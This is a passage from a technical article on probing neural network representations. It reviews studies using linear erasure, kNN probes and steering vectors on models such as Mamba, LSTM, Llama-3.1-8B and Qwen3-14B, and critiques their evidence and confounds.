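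Jiang then applied INLP, the repeated linear erasure described earlier, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions. These are some of the results, where a loss of 100% would bring the model down to chance:

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
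|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (chance 50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% (chance 50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (chance 50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (chance 17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Permutations, LSTM | 100 | 56% (chance 17%) | 93% | 0% |

The Mamba-2 results are good evidence that the model needs what was removed, because almost nothing linearly decodable remained, the model lost nearly all its accuracy, and removing random directions did little harm. The LSTM results are weaker evidence. A new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy after the removal, so by Jiang's argument the large loss of accuracy shows only that the model needs the 100 removed directions, not that it needs parity itself. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to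 chance.

In one run of Mamba on parity, by contrast, a new probe scored 51% after 23 directions were removed, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have kept parity in a nonlinear form, or its later computation may not have depended on parity at that layer. Linear erasure can leave neighbors intact, so a kNN probe on the erased vectors would be a useful additional check that takes little compute. A kNN probe alone doesn't help to design such a removal, because it has no weight vector to supply a direction.

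The layer where a linear probe works best can also differ from the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer, on the bracket task. The probe peaked at 98.8% at layer 11, but removing its direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points.

Removing a direction from a hidden layer is more informative if it harms some tasks and spares others. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. At one layer, they removed the direction between the average text vector and the average image vector. Accuracy on written navigation puzzles fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. In two other models, which have separate pathways for understanding and generating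 images, a probe could decode spatial information in the understanding pathway. Removing directions there didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning, but removing one from the generation pathway did. These results are evidence only about the directions removed, because the same information may survive elsewhere.

### Failures that a probe detects and steering does not correct

If a probe can detect that a model is about to fail, pushing the hidden vectors the other way might prevent the failure. Liu (2026) tested this in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, using Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. The target was a type of failure Liu calls overthinking, in which the model gives a wrong answer after a long chain of reasoning but answers the same question correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts.

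A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, a modest result because always guessing "other" would score 66.7%. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but balanced accuracy is 62.3% in the detailed results. A separate probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers scored higher, at 81.5%.

Liu then added fixed vectors to the hidden states during generation, in 29 configurations, and tested them on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. The table shows some of these results, along with other interventions:

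| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add the direction for the detected type of failure | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add the direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove a random direction (mean of ten) | +0.3 |
| Apply a small trained nonlinear network | +2.8 |

In three conditions that Liu examined closely, the interventions changed 38–56% of the answers, and the same code could steer the model's refusals, so the interventions were not simply too weak. But a single comparison can't rule out a small benefit. For the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu calculates that a true gain of 2.5 points would almost never produce 29 results near zero, but the configurations are not independent tests because they share the same questions.

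Liu's main explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with a general difference between right and wrong answers, so pushing along it disturbs useful computation. Timing may matter just as much. The probe read the last token of a finished answer, but at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, its accuracy was 54.4% (chance is 50%). Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, perhaps too late to prevent the mistake.

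The 3.6-point loss from removing the overthinking direction shows that the direction matters. By Jiang's argument, it doesn't show that the model uses a representation of overthinking, because Liu removed only one direction. Failed steering doesn't rule out that the model uses one, because a network could use a property in a way that no fixed shift can improve.

The vectors were still useful for prediction. A related probe, trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones, had an AUC of 0.61 on the test questions. When the model answered only the 60% of questions on which this probe was most confident, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Using the probe this way requires only a reliable correlation, whether or not the network uses the information the probe reads.

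### Reasoning or format?

A probe can also score perfectly by detecting the wrong property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* probes Qwen3-14B on 750 questions, 250 for each of three kinds of reasoning. Each kind comes from a different dataset: deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0 (logic problems), inductive questions from ARC-Challenge (science questions), and abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified the questions by kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

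A second probe identified the source dataset, also with 100% accuracy, which was inevitable because the two labels always coincide. One clue was the number of answer options, since αNLI questions have two and the others have four. But the probe also separated the two four-option datasets almost perfectly, so differences in topic and wording probably helped too.

The paper's main evidence for a format effect is a regression that predicts the hidden vectors from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. Subtracting these predictions from the vectors reduced probe accuracy to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. But subtracting everything the source predicts also removes the average difference between the kinds of reasoning, whatever caused it. As with linear erasure, a linear probe would then fail even if the original vectors had encoded only reasoning. The paper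 partly acknowledges this, noting that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggests repeating it without the source.

The other checks are inconclusive. Steering toward another kind of reasoning corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions. Format could plausibly explain the perfect score, and the score is certainly not evidence of separate reasoning processes. It remains unclear whether the model also represents the kind of reasoning.

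### What the neighbors can reveal

Replacing the linear probe with kNN would not remove this confound. Every stored LogiQA vector has the label "deductive", so a LogiQA question that lands near other LogiQA questions gets the right label whether they share a form of reasoning or just a layout. The paper includes no kNN probe, but it does report how often a vector lay within the region of another class, based on neighbor distances. This happened for less than 1.5% of vectors, so kNN would probably have scored close to 100% too. Their agreement would then have looked like confirmation, even though the same confound affected both probes.

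The advantage of kNN is that its predictions rest on actual examples. A researcher can read the 20 questions behind a prediction and check whether they share a topic, template or length with the query. A simple test is to exclude all neighbors from the query's own dataset. In this example, no neighbor with the right label would remain, so accuracy would fall to zero and the confound would be obvious.

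A better dataset would make the neighbors more informative. Suppose it had equal numbers of questions for each combination of the three kinds of reasoning and three formats. By chance, about a third of a query's neighbors would share its format and about a third would share its kind of reasoning. If 19 of 20 neighbors shared its format but only 7 shared its kind of reasoning, format would clearly dominate the distances. Repeating the vote with only neighbors from the other two formats would test whether the kind of reasoning has any influence when the neighbors don't share the query's format.

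Such a result would not rule out a linear signal. Reasoning could be encoded along a direction that varies too little to have much effect on which examples are neighbors, so the linear probe needs its own test, such as training on two formats and testing on the third. Reading examples also makes it easy to find an explanation afterward, because any 20 questions have something in common. It is safer to choose the attributes in advance and compare how often they match among the neighbors and among random examples with the same label.
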